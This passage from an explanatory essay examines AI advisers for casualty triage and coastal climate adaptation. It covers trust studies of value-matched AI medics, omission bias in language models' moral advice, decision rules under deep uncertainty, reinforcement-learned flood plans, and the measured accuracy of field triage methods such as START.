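- **Merit focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone favours patients close to their own military unit.
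- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Each participant first made a series of triage decisions. The researchers then showed them decisions from a system that matched their attributes, a system that differed from those attributes as much as possible, and a baseline system with no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each system.

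Participants trusted systems more when the systems' decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak. It was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so alignment explained only about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to delegate to either the matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Even a slight preference can decide a forced choice, so the 85% does not mean that medics would hand over 85% of their decisions.

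British researchers ran similar trials with DARPA in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and RAF Brize Norton. Langford reports in the *UK Defence Journal* that they set up AI systems to share or depart from each participant's priorities, presented each system as a "lead medic", and asked whether the participant would delegate to it. The researchers revealed only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This keeps general opinions about AI out of the answers, but the trials therefore can't show whether people would delegate to a system they knew was an AI. The researchers were still analysing the results when Langford wrote.

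All these experiments measured trust and willingness to delegate, not whether patients would do better. A medic might trust a system because it shares the medic's mistakes. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by one of the programme's developers, says that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85% in the next phase, which concerns cybersecurity. That target makes sense only if someone has shown separately that the delegated decisions are good.

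In Kitware's design, a language model scores each option against the attributes, and a separate statistical model uses the scores to choose. This is still useful because, as with an external threshold, people can inspect the scores and the choice separately and find out which went wrong.

### Whose loyalties should it copy?

A system that follows instructions better will also carry out unfair ones more reliably. If a medic favours members of their own unit, a system that matches the medic will too. Hu and colleagues' scenarios included a "low fairness" target, which can mean favouring friends or people of high status, and their methods worked at least as well for low targets as for high ones.

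Supporters of pluralism, the view that AI systems should serve people with different values, can reasonably reply that experienced medics disagree and that often no answer is clearly right. A system without a personal profile isn't neutral, since it applies whatever priorities it learned in training. A medic's loyalties can still affect decisions when they go unrecorded, and measuring them at least makes them visible.

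This argument is persuasive for some attributes. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found depends on judgments about risk and terrain, and two good medics may differ. A system that takes over from one of them could reasonably continue in the same style. But merit and affiliation concern who the patient is. The casualties did not choose the medic, and their survival shouldn't depend on whose profile the system has loaded. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated, which rules out treating a member of one's own unit before an enemy with worse injuries.

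Moral merit is also hard to judge in practice. The thief scenario states who did what, but a medic at a real crash has seconds per casualty and may be guessing. Software could then repeat one medic's guesses and prejudices at many scenes, and a numerical score could make them look objective.

An institution can measure medics' biases without building them into an AI adviser. A trainer could show medics their affiliation scores, or the adviser could point out when hiding the casualties' units changes a medic's ranking. The case for pluralism is stronger for communities than for individual medics. If people decide in public that health workers should have priority, the rule is open to challenge and applies to everyone, unlike one medic's private preference. An institution should therefore fix which facts about patients may count, and allow personal profiles only within those limits. The simplest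 way to enforce this is to withhold information about unit membership and blame from the adviser.

### Biases in the models themselves

Moral biases that models acquire in training can also interfere with following the stated priorities. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas. The models were more likely than the human participants to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias.

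The models also tended to answer "no", while the human participants did not. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may say "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it, so its advice depends on which question the user asks.

The last experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version without that training did not. Training the model to behave well in conversation may therefore have made its moral advice less consistent.

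*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more models with pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. The first question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. The second is whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. Answering "no" to both shows omission bias, because it lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other. Answering "yes" to both shows the opposite bias, towards action. The table gives results for five models on 218 such pairs.

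| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The study's dilemmas were chosen because moral theories disagree on them. The five models' average omission bias was 16.6% on these dilemmas and 7.5% on a random sample from the larger pool. Moral theories often disagree about decisions involving irreversible loss too, so the higher figure may be more relevant.

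Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts on eight other models, which chose inaction both times in 30% of pairs on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut this to 14%, and asking for a general moral principle first cut it to 21%. The other two prompts seemed plausible but increased it, to 40% when models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they imagined the situation with the default reversed. The researchers suggest that models that commit to an answer early tend to justify it. Step-by-step reasoning only partly solved the problem, because it also raised the share of pairs in which models chose action both times from 6% to 14%.

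A general instruction to act more often would be a mistake, because the direction of the bias depends on the task. In Atkinson's study of university students, GPT-4o recommended far too many interventions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that a change as superficial as relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also change a model's moral judgments.

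Models may also treat patients differently because of who they are. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas on nine models and found significant biases involving protected attributes in all of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race in ChatGPT Health, but their data were compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

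A hospital can test its adviser for these biases by asking about the same patients in several ways. It can ask whether to put patient C on a ventilator, then ask again after saying that staff will do so unless someone stops them. It can also change the order of the patients, the labels or a patient's race. If the adviser is following the hospital's priorities, it should recommend ventilators for the same people each time. When its answer changes, it should report that it has no stable recommendation and leave the choice to the doctor.

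## Choosing a plan when the probabilities are unknown

In the example of the eroding street, the council knew that the sea was equally likely to advance slowly or quickly. Now suppose that scientists disagree about how quickly the sea will rise near a coastal village, and nobody can give odds that everyone accepts. The village council can build a wall, move everyone inland now, or take a staged approach, which means raising the dunes, reserving land inland and moving people only if the sea reaches an agreed level. The table gives each plan's total cost over the century in millions of dollars, including flood damage.

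| Plan | Slow rise | Middle rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 60 | 70 | 160 |
| Retreat now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Staged | 50 | 85 | 110 |

Each plan is the cheapest in one of the three futures, so the choice depends on how the council deals with not knowing which future it will get.

### Three answers from one table

The council could ask the scientists for their best guess anyway. If they settle on 45% for slow, 50% for middle and 5% for fast, the wall's average cost in millions of dollars is 0.45 × 60 + 0.50 × 70 + 0.05 × 160 = 70. The staged plan costs 70.5 and retreat costs 90, so the wall is cheapest by half a million dollars. But moving a single percentage point from middle to fast makes the staged plan cheaper than the wall, and no climate model is precise enough to distinguish a 5% chance from a 6% chance.

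A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any plan would have had in that future. For example, if the sea rises fast, the wall costs 160 and retreat would have cost 90, so the wall's regret is 70.

| Plan | Slow rise | Middle rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Retreat now | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Staged | 0 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

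A council that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should choose the staged plan.

It could also look for a plan that is good enough in every future, which decision theorists call satisficing. If the village can't pay more than $100 million, only retreat is good enough, because the other two plans cost more than that when the sea rises fast.

All three answers are defensible, but each criterion contains a value judgment. Averaging counts a 5% chance of a $160 million bill as a cost of $8 million. That makes sense for an insurer with many unrelated risks, but the village will get only one outcome. Even a national government can't rely on good and bad luck cancelling out across its villages, because the sea will rise for all of them at once.

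Regret compares plans only with each other, so it doesn't account for what the village can afford. An extra $20 million counts the same whether it takes the bill from 50 to 70 or from 90 to 110, even if a bill of 100 would bankrupt the village. The result also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose an engineer proposes a regional barrier that would cost the village 150 if the sea rises slowly, 120 in the middle case and 60 if it rises fast, because neighbouring towns would share the bill only if they needed the barrier too. The barrier's own largest regret is 100, so nobody would choose it. But adding it to the list raises the staged plan's largest regret to 50, so retreat, at 40, becomes the best choice.

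A fixed limit treats a cost of 99 as a success and 101 as a failure. It also doesn't account for how much a safe plan wastes in the more likely futures. The outcome depends heavily on where the council sets the limit. At 110, the staged plan also passes. At 85, retreat fails in every future, while the other two plans pass in two out of three.

All three criteria also depend on a fair price for everything in the table. Suppose the residents say that losing their village would be worth $25 million to them on top of the moving costs. Retreat then costs 115 in every future, the staged plan costs 135 in the fast future, and no plan meets the limit of 100. An AI adviser that reports a single best plan makes several of these judgments for the council. It should instead show which plan is best under each criterion and what the council would have to believe or value to prefer that plan.

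### Robust decision making, step by step

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making to find plans that do tolerably well across many futures. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) states the goal as managing uncertainty through the choice of action instead of relying on science to remove it.

The process starts with framing, in which the people involved list what they can't control, what they could do, how they will judge success, and how these things affect each other. In the village, the uncertainties might include the speed of sea-level rise, the frequency of storms, building costs and how long the state takes to approve a project. Analysts then build a computer model that calculates the cost of any plan under any combination of these conditions.

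Next, they run each plan through many possible futures, perhaps 1,000 instead of three. The model only has to show what would happen if a given set of assumptions were true, so nobody has to believe that it predicts what will happen.

The analysts then look for the conditions in which a plan fails, a step called scenario discovery. Suppose the wall costs more than $100 million in 200 of the 1,000 futures. An algorithm searches for a simple description of those failures and finds that most occur when the sea rises by more than 9 millimetres a year and storms become more frequent. If 180 futures meet both conditions and the wall fails in 150 of them, the description captures 75% of the failures (150 of 200), and about 83% of the futures it picks out are failures (150 of 180). Adding a third condition might raise the second percentage, but the description would probably miss more failures and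 be harder for the council to remember.

The analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range, without trying to match how likely each one is, so the 200 failures do not mean that the wall has a 20% chance of failing. An adviser that reports "fails in 20% of futures" should explain this, because most readers will take the figure as a probability.

Once the council knows how a plan fails, it can revise the plan. It might build the wall on a wider foundation so that engineers can raise it later, or reserve land inland in case the wall isn't enough. The analysts then run the revised plan through the same futures and look for new weaknesses. They might find that it fails when other buyers take the inland plots first.

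The last step is to compare the advantages and disadvantages of each plan. If slow and middle rise are equally likely, the plan with the lowest average cost depends only on the chance of fast rise. The wall is cheapest when that chance is below about 5%, the staged plan between 5% and 53%, and retreat above 53%. One councillor who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts it at 40% can therefore both vote for the staged plan without first settling a disagreement that might take years to resolve.

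The method can't reveal failures in futures that nobody included, or correct a mistake in the model. Lempert recommends using several models and having the people affected help develop the plans. In Buxton, analysts could run every plan through a model in which the groins hold the beach and another in which they only slow its erosion. The village could then choose a plan that works in both models without first settling that dispute.

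Info-gap theory, a related approach, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a plan misses its target. Suppose the best estimate is 6 millimetres of sea-level rise a year. If the wall stays within budget up to 9 millimetres and the staged plan up to 11, the wall can tolerate an error of 3 and the staged plan an error of 5. The main criticism is that the method works outward from an estimate that may be little more than a guess. If the true figure could be 15, knowing how the plans perform near 6 is not much help.

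### Can't people always assign probabilities?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would say that the probabilities are never really unknown. An analyst can ask a councillor whether they would rather bet on fast sea-level rise or on drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 10 of them red, and then change the number of red balls until the councillor is indifferent. The share of red balls at that point is the probability the councillor assigns to fast rise. Even if a council refuses to state a probability, its choice implies one. If slow and middle rise are equally likely, a council that chooses the staged plan to save money is acting as though the chance of fast rise were between 5% and 53%. Criteria that don't use probabilities can also give strange results, as when a barrier that nobody wanted changed the choice between two other plans.

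People can always produce a number, but it may contain very little information. A scientist who says 5% might just as easily have said 6%, and in the village that difference is enough to change the plan. A council of seven also has seven sets of beliefs, and averaging them requires deciding how much each person's judgment should count.

A careful Bayesian can respond by trying a range of probabilities and checking whether the best plan changes. This is almost the same as robust decision making, in which analysts also test plans under many sets of probabilities. The two sides still disagree about whether to settle the probabilities before or after comparing the plans. A hospital with years of records on similar patients should settle them first, because ignoring good data would lead to avoidable deaths. Comparing the plans first is better for a village whose experts disagree, because it shows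 which disagreements affect the choice of plan.

The Bayesian argument is still partly right, because deciding which futures to include is itself a judgment about probability. Without the fast future, the wall would have the smallest maximum regret (10), and all three plans would stay under the $100 million limit. If someone added a future in which the sea rose by five metres, and the limit had to hold in every future, that one scenario would determine the plan. An adviser should therefore explain why it included its most extreme futures and show how the ranking changes without them.

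### Adaptive pathways

The staged plan is a simple adaptive pathway, like London's plan for its flood defences. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the idea to the Netherlands, where new climate scenarios had forced officials to update existing plans. Researchers wanted a method that depended less on particular scenarios, so they began to ask under what conditions a measure would stop working, instead of in which year.

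A measure reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets its objective. If the village's dunes can protect it against up to 0.5 metres of sea-level rise, their tipping point is 0.5 metres, whether the sea reaches that level in 2060 or 2110. A new climate projection changes the expected date, but the council doesn't have to redesign the plan.

The next measure takes time to prepare, so the council needs a trigger, an observable value reached before the tipping point, at which it starts work. *A yearly maximum sea level simulator and its applications* studies this problem for Stockholm, using an imagined settlement that a sea wall could protect. It assumes that protection starts working ten years after the sea passes the trigger level. Many simulated futures then show how the choice of trigger affects the risk of flooding.

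The village can work out a rough trigger by hand. If the next step takes 10 years and the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, it will rise another 0.1 metres during the work, so the council must start when the sea has risen by 0.4 metres. Because sea level varies from year to year, the council would be wise to use a ten-year average. That average reflects the sea level of about five years ago, which at this rate is about 0.05 metres too low, so the trigger should be an average rise of 0.35 metres.

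Work triggered at 0.35 metres will finish decades before anyone needs it if the sea rises by only 4 millimetres a year, and too late if it rises by 15 millimetres a year. The council therefore needs a cost ratio between acting too late and acting too early, as in the decision to end a rescue.

Plans also need ways to transfer from one measure to another. Suppose an ordinary wall costs $50 million and replacing it later with a higher one would cost $60 million. A wall with a wide foundation costs $60 million, but raising it would cost only $20 million. The wide foundation costs $10 million more now and saves $40 million if the village needs a higher wall, so it is worth building if the chance of that is above 25% (ignoring interest). This is another example of the option value described earlier. Haasnoot and colleagues describe such transfer costs as a measure of how expensive it is to change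 an earlier choice. Planners often draw the options as a metro map, with measures as lines, tipping points as the ends of lines and transfers as stations.

An AI adviser can keep this map up to date. It can compare new measurements with the triggers, estimate the time until each one, and warn the council when a transfer is about to become impossible. It should not move a trigger on its own, because the council set the triggers before it knew who would have to leave.

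### What a decade of practice has shown

Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers on adaptive pathways and found that the approach is widely used, including in London, New York, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Bangladesh. Of these papers, 167 include a case study, but only 68 of those case studies involved the people affected or other stakeholders. Only 18 papers identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set the trigger values a council needs to know when to take the next step.

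Few places have fully carried out their plans. The review attributes this to planning rules written for fixed designs, officials' reluctance to leave developers uncertain, pressure for quick profits from building, and short political cycles. US courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties. *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation* (Valente and Pinho, 2025) also found few real cases of the approach in official plans for coastal land. The Dutch Delta Programme is an exception, with long-term funding, a legal basis and a review every six years.

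The evidence that pathways lead to better decisions is weaker than the evidence that planners like them. The review says the approach has given decision-makers more confidence, but its main support for this is the number of places that have used it. Its authors, some of whom helped develop the method, drew partly on their own experience. Sea level also rises too slowly to have shown yet whether a ten-year-old method works.

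In one case, on the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, officials and residents were relieved to learn that they didn't have to pay for everything at once. In another, planners who had learned more about the uncertainty cited that uncertainty to justify a fixed design, partly because they doubted they could enforce later steps.

When residents near New Zealand's Hutt River saw that the flood plan could proceed in stages, they asked for managed retreat early. The money was available then and might not be later, and they thought ending the uncertainty sooner was fairer to the people affected. This is a serious objection to flexible plans. A staged plan that keeps a council's options open may leave a family living behind the dunes unsure for 30 years whether to repair the roof. The cost table leaves out the burden of this uncertainty, so an adviser should ask residents about it before recommending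 waiting.

### Learning a plan for Manhattan

Planners usually choose triggers and actions by judgment and then test them. An AI system can instead search for a good rule by trial and error. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this for Manhattan's flood defences in *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*. *A Flood Damage Allowance Framework for Coastal Protection With Deep Uncertainty* estimates that a once-in-a-century flood would reach an area with more than $50 billion of property there, and that average annual flood losses could grow from $0.1 billion to about $1.6 billion by 2070.

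In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions in a simulation, receives a score, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses*, the simulated planners made a decision every ten years until 2100, taking account of the sea-level rise observed so far and about 80,000 scenarios of what might follow. They scored better when the cost of the defences plus the expected flood damage was lower, so spending $30 million on a wall and suffering $15 million of damage would beat spending $10 million and suffering $50 million.

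The alternatives included the method that New York and other cities now use, which is to build for a historic 100-year flood plus a projected rise in sea level. PreventionWeb's *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* also lists dynamic programming and Bayesian approaches among them. When the only option was a seawall that could grow over time, the learned strategy had these advantages:

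| | Moderate emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Saving compared with conventional methods | 6–36% | 9–77% |
| Further saving when retreat and flood-proofing were allowed | 5% | 15% |

The ranges are probably wide because the researchers compared different methods. If so, the saving over the best conventional method is closer to 6% or 9%, and the larger figures mainly show how expensive it is to build once and never adjust. In *The Most Cost-Effective Approaches to Protect Against Rising Seas Are Flexible, Adaptable* (Golugula, 2025), Robert Kopp, one of the researchers, explains the problem with deciding only once. Planners risk enormous damage if they give too little weight to very high sea levels, and waste money if they give too much. This choice matters less if they can raise the wall later.

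The further savings came from combining measures by elevation. The plan was to retreat from the lowest land, flood-proof buildings on the land above it, and protect property on higher ground further inland. A planner who compares "wall" with "retreat" for the whole of Manhattan would never find this plan. An adviser should therefore be able to divide an area and mix measures, but it also has to show which residents live in the part the city would give up.

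### When the simulator is wrong

These savings occurred in simulations, so they depend on how well the simulations match reality. Feng and colleagues tested one kind of error by giving the strategies misleading information about the climate. The learned strategy lost less than the conventional ones because it kept updating with new observations of the sea. A 2024 preprint of the study adds that, when projections may be badly wrong, preparing for the worst is more worthwhile if the plan can adapt. This is probably because a city with an adaptable plan can stop building once it learns that it was too pessimistic.

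Measuring the sea can correct a bad projection of sea level, but not every error in the simulator. If the simulator underestimates the damage from a flooded subway by half, decades of tide-gauge readings won't reveal the mistake. A learned strategy may also behave unpredictably in conditions not covered in training. If the sea in the simulator never rose by more than 15 millimetres a year, the program will still recommend a wall height when the real sea is rising by 25 millimetres a year, with no warning that the recommendation is a guess.

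The simulated planners also made a new decision every decade for the rest of the century, whereas the review of adaptive pathways suggests that real councils run out of money, lose elections and put things off. Building a low wall now with a plan to raise it in 2045 is dangerous if nobody raises it. Developers should test a learned strategy with missed decisions and late construction, and in a simulator that a different team built. They should also compare it with a simple trigger rule that the council can read. If the simple rule does nearly as well, the council should use it, because it will be easier to check and to defend in public.

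Disputed values are a harder problem, because no observation can settle them. A reinforcement learner needs a score, and the Manhattan study's score added up dollars, so a dollar of damage to an office tower counts as much as a dollar of damage to someone's only home. A plan therefore scores better by protecting expensive property first. Developers could change the score, but they would then be deciding how much a poor household's loss should count.

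It is better to keep the objectives separate. Garner and Keller (2017), in *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies*, criticised traditional coastal planning methods for often leaving out trade-offs, rare disasters and future learning. They used a computer search to find rules that link observations to actions, and scored each rule on several objectives. Such a search drops clearly inferior rules, as the adviser did when comparing plans for graves and nests, and leaves people to choose among the rest.

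This search works less well as the number of objectives grows. A council can see the trade-off between two objectives on a curve, but with ten objectives almost every plan is the best at something, so the search discards very little. The adviser then has to help people work out which differences matter to them, perhaps by asking them to choose between pairs of plans. It should also report any plan that different groups would accept for different reasons.

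### Framing the problem with a language model

All these methods depend on a first step in which people describe their problem and analysts turn the description into a model. This step is slow and expensive, and residents who can't read equations often have little influence on it. Pei and colleagues, whose lake pollution and electricity market experiments were discussed earlier, wanted to speed it up. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant a description of each problem and asked it, in turn, to list the parts of a model, describe the problem from the viewpoints of different groups, combine these viewpoints into one model, and write the program. People checked the result at each stage and asked for corrections.

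The lake problem is a useful test because it involves an irreversible loss. A town earns money from activities that pollute a lake. The lake removes some of the pollution naturally, but its sediment also releases some back into the water. Above a critical level, the lake releases pollution faster than it can remove it, and the water becomes permanently choked with algae. If X is the pollution in the lake and b is the rate of natural removal, the critical level in the version that Pei and colleagues ran is where

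X² / (1 + X²) = bX.

At the researchers' removal rate of 0.42, the critical pollution level is about 0.54. If the true rate is 0.40, the critical level is 0.50. A town that lets pollution reach 0.52 would therefore be safe in the first case but lose the lake in the second, even if it stopped polluting at once. Nobody knows the true removal rate, so the critical level is uncertain too. ChatGPT treated it as a constant in its first answer, a seemingly minor technical error that would have hidden the most important danger in the problem. The researchers noticed the error and fixed it with one further prompt.

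Over four runs, the lake problem needed an average of 0.8 corrections at the first stage and 2.5 at the programming stage. In the run the paper describes in detail, the program contained three mistakes, including a search for the critical level that gave the wrong answer under the default settings. Such mistakes are easy to miss because a program can run normally and still produce wrong numbers. The researchers caught them by testing individual calculations and comparing against a standard version of the problem.

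A real village has no standard version to compare with. The second experiment is closer to a village's situation, because Pei and colleagues also gave the model a short, incomplete account of the electricity market. From this account, the model at first identified none of the eight deep uncertainties in the full description, and it needed an average of 4.5 corrections to complete the first stage. The people who supplied those corrections already knew what was missing. Villagers who forget to mention an uncertainty can't rely on the model to identify it.

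The researchers also hope that language models will suggest viewpoints that planners overlook. This would be valuable because the people who lose most from a plan are often absent when others frame the problem. But the experiments didn't test this, because the researchers chose the two viewpoints for each problem in advance. They also preferred the Instant version of ChatGPT to the slower Thinking version, which kept adding elements that weren't in the description. Such additions are a nuisance when testing against a known answer, but they could be the most useful part of the output for a village trying to find out what it has forgotten.

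Newer language models probably make fewer programming mistakes, but they still can't know what residents haven't told them. A council could ask one to draft the framing, including a list of people the plan might harm and assumptions that might be wrong. Residents would then delete, correct and add items before anyone ran the planning model. The adviser should keep each version, so that anyone who later loses a home can see whether the planners considered their situation and, if it was left out, who made that decision.

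## Advice for sorting casualties after a disaster

Responders at a bombing or a train crash have only seconds to assess each casualty, so they follow a rule written years earlier. Anyone proposing an AI adviser for this work should compare it with that rule, which costs almost nothing and needs no power.

### Tagging a casualty with START

A responder using START first calls on everyone who can walk to move to a meeting point. These people get green tags for now. The responder then goes to each remaining casualty and stops at the first step that settles the colour:

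1. If the person isn't breathing, open the airway by repositioning the head. Someone who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag, and someone who starts breathing gets a red one.
2. If the person takes more than 30 breaths a minute, the tag is red.
3. If there is no pulse at the wrist, the tag is red. (The original version tests circulation by pressing a fingernail and checking whether its colour returns within two seconds.)
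4. Ask the person to do something simple, such as squeeze a hand. Those who can't do it get red, and those who can get yellow.

The only treatments allowed along the way are opening airways and stopping heavy bleeding.

START assigns its black tag without predicting survival. A casualty with burns over most of the body who is still breathing gets a red or yellow tag, however poor the prospects. In SALT, a later American method, when a living casualty fails one of the checks, the responder judges whether that person is likely to survive with the resources at hand. Those likely to survive get a red tag. The others get a grey tag and are classed as "expectant", a separate category from the dead.

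An AI forecast could help most in judging whether a casualty is likely to survive with the resources available. But it could also cause the death it predicts, because casualties tagged grey (unlikely to survive) wait until those tagged red (in need of immediate care) have been treated.

### How accurate the field methods are

*Does START Triage Work?* (Kahn, Schultz and colleagues, 2009) checked the method against a real disaster, a train crash in California. The crash had 265 victims, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, and the researchers compared the tags of 148 of them with their hospital outcomes. Responders had given 22 people red tags, which mark the most urgent cases. Judged by outcome, only two people needed a red tag, and both had received one. START identified 100% of the most urgent cases, but because there were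 only two, the confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%.

Of the 148 patients, 79 had a tag that was too urgent and three had one that was not urgent enough. The tags were more accurate for ranking patients than for assigning each one the right urgency. A patient from a more serious outcome group had an 81% chance of having a more urgent tag than a patient from a less serious one.

START erred in the opposite direction on another group of patients. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a review of 13 studies, describes a test by Bhalla and colleagues on 100 injured people in the United States. START under-triaged 33% of them and over-triaged 12%. Only 13.8% of the patients who needed a red tag (4 of 29) received one.

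The mix of patients explains part of the difference. Most people on the train had minor injuries, and nobody can under-triage a person who belongs in the lowest category. Each study also used its own definition of who needed a red tag. A single accuracy figure for START would therefore mean little, and so would one for any AI system tested on only one disaster.

After an earthquake in Taiwan, researchers applied START to the records of 105 people who had come to one emergency department. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* reports that START correctly identified 82% of the people doctors later sent home, but only 55% of those they didn't send home. Using it to decide who could go home would have meant wrongly discharging about 9 of the 20 people who couldn't. The hospital's usual five-level scale had the same AUC, 0.71.

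Newer triage tools do not always predict death better than older ones. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a review for a clinical guideline, includes a comparison of ten tools on the records of 195,709 trauma patients. For predicting death among patients aged 16 to 64, START had an AUC of 0.80, and the "sieve" of Britain's National Ambulance Resilience Unit had 0.79. The MPTT-24, a newer British tool, had 0.47, slightly worse than chance (0.50).

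The MPTT-24's developers designed it to find people who need a life-saving procedure, so it can be useful even if it predicts death poorly. Someone with a bleed that a surgeon can fix needs help urgently and will probably live, while someone with an unsurvivable head injury will die even with treatment. A tool that correctly ranks the first person above the second will score poorly as a predictor of death. A service that compares AI advisers on accuracy should first check what each one predicts.

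England has since introduced Ten Second Triage, which police officers and firefighters can also use. It drops breath counting and labels people "not breathing" instead of "dead", which leaves declaring death to someone qualified.

### When over-triage kills

Over-triage is usually less harmful than under-triage on an ordinary night, because a patient who turns out not to need a bed can give it up. After a disaster, that patient may be taking the last bed from someone who needs it.

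Suppose there are 100 casualties, 20 of them critical, and 20 places in operating theatres and intensive care. One tool has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the critical patients) and 70% specificity (it does not flag 70% of the others). It flags 18 critical patients and 24 others, 42 in all. If staff fill the 20 places by choosing at random among the 42, they reach about 9 critical patients. A second tool has 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 15 critical patients and 4 others, so everyone it flags gets a place, including all 15 critical patients.

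Now suppose there are 50 places. Staff can take everyone whom either tool flags and give the spare places to other casualties at random. For the table, also suppose that critical patients have a 10% chance of dying with a place and a 50% chance without one.

| | 20 places | 50 places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patients reached, first tool | 8.6 | 18.3 |
| Critical patients reached, second tool | 15.1 | 16.9 |
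| Share of critical patients who die, first tool | 33% | 13% |
| Share of critical patients who die, second tool | 20% | 16% |

The first tool becomes the better one at 38 places. A service that buys a tool because of its sensitivity may therefore have one that suits a bus crash but is the wrong choice for an earthquake.

The simplest remedy is for the adviser to give each casualty a probability instead of a yes or no. The dispatcher can then rank casualties by probability and fill the available places from the top of the list, so the cut-off moves as places open and close. Scarcity also affects whether a small gain in accuracy is worthwhile. In a study of 530,695 trauma patients described in the guideline review, moving everyone over 75 from green to yellow raised START's AUC for predicting death from 0.846 to 0.858. But it also moved 53,195 people up a category, where they would compete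 with those already there.

### The evidence from bombings

The best-known evidence that over-triage causes deaths comes from *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (2002), by the American surgeon Eric Frykberg. For ten bombings, he plotted the over-triage rate (the share of people sent for urgent care who didn't need it) against the death rate among critically injured people who had initially survived the blast. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.92.

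Chance alone is unlikely to explain the correlation between over-triage and deaths, even with only ten events. If the ten were a random sample of bombings, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.69 to 0.98. Confounding is a bigger concern. A bomb that brings down a building causes worse injuries and more confusion than one in an open street, and the confusion makes responders more likely to send everyone to hospital. Over-triage and deaths would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

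Both rates also depend on how many people the researchers count as critical. Suppose responders send 60 people for urgent care and 5 critical patients die. If the researchers count 20 patients as critical, over-triage is 67% and the death rate among critical patients is 25%. If a stricter definition counts only 10, over-triage is 83% and the death rate is 50%. Differences in definition between reports could therefore produce part of the correlation.

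The London bombings of July 2005 are a useful test because they came after Frykberg's paper. *Reduction in critical mortality in urban mass casualty incidents* (Aylwin, König and colleagues, 2006) reported that responders gave 55 people priority and that 20 of them were critically injured, an over-triage rate of 64%. Three of the 20 died, a 15% death rate that the researchers called low and did not attribute to a shortage of resources. London had many large hospitals near the bomb sites, so it was closer to the column with 50 places than to the one with 20.

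Over-triage probably kills when it uses up something a critical patient needs at that moment, and does little harm otherwise. A service can't use the correlation between over-triage and deaths to predict how many extra deaths each extra point of over-triage will cause. An adviser should count places and casualties at the scene instead of applying the same penalty for over-triage in every disaster.

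### Robots that look for casualties

DARPA, which also ran the In the Moment programme, has paid for the largest public test of machines in field triage. Its Triage Challenge had one competition for robots and drones that find and assess casualties from a distance, and another for algorithms that predict treatment needs from patient data. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes trials in which the 20 casualties were volunteers and realistic manikins, some of them under debris or inside vehicles. The team's software combined the outputs of several perception programs into probabilities, so it could still give an estimate when a casualty was only partly visible.

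A robot that can't touch people is unable to complete START's first step. If a drone detects no chest movement, the person may be dead or may have a blocked airway that a responder could clear in seconds. Such a robot should therefore never assign a black tag. It should report "not breathing, airway not opened" and send the nearest human there first.

In the September 2025 event, teams faced a simulated plane crash and a night ambush, with runs of up to 30 minutes. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for that year lists the points. Locating a casualty earned 5, correctly reporting whether there was severe bleeding earned 4, and a heart rate within five beats a minute earned 1. Early reports earned extra. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the results, of which these are the top five:

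| Team | Night ambush | Plane crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |
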